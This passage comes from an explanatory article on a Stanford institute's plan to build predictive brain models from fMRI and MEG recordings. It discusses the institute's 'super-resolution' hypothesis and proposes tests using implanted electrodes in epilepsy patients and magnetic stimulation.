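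The institute's boldest claim is its "super-resolution modeling hypothesis". It holds that a model that has to match both kinds of recording, plus behaviour, will predict brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can record, comparable to the detail from electrodes inside the skull. The difficulty is that a huge number of firing patterns among the neurons in a cubic millimetre of cortex would produce the same scan. Behaviour and precise timing rule out some of these patterns, but nobody knows whether they rule out enough. Zanichelli and colleagues consider scans of this type too coarse for emulating a brain.

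The Stanford group could test the hypothesis directly with volunteers who have epilepsy and already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The group could train the model on scanner data alone, then use it to predict what the electrodes will record while the volunteers watch new scenes. If the model beat simpler ones, it would have passed a test that most wrong models should fail.

The institute already plans to check the model on conditions left out of training, on other groups' datasets and against simpler baselines. Hadidi and colleagues' work on language models shows why the baselines matter. None of these checks involves changing the brain, but the project's medical aim depends on predicting such changes. In *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, Chan (2026) quotes Yamins, one of the project's researchers, asking where one would have to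 intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. A model can predict how people respond to films without showing where to intervene. The researchers could state the model's prediction, then stimulate a chosen spot in healthy volunteers' brains with magnetic pulses through the scalp.

The Transmitter says questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it will be to science. Brunton's objection to models without bodies also applies, because a person lying in an fMRI scanner can barely move, though the MEG helmet allows more natural movement. On 11 November the team was waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants, so it could still write down its hardest tests before collecting any data.
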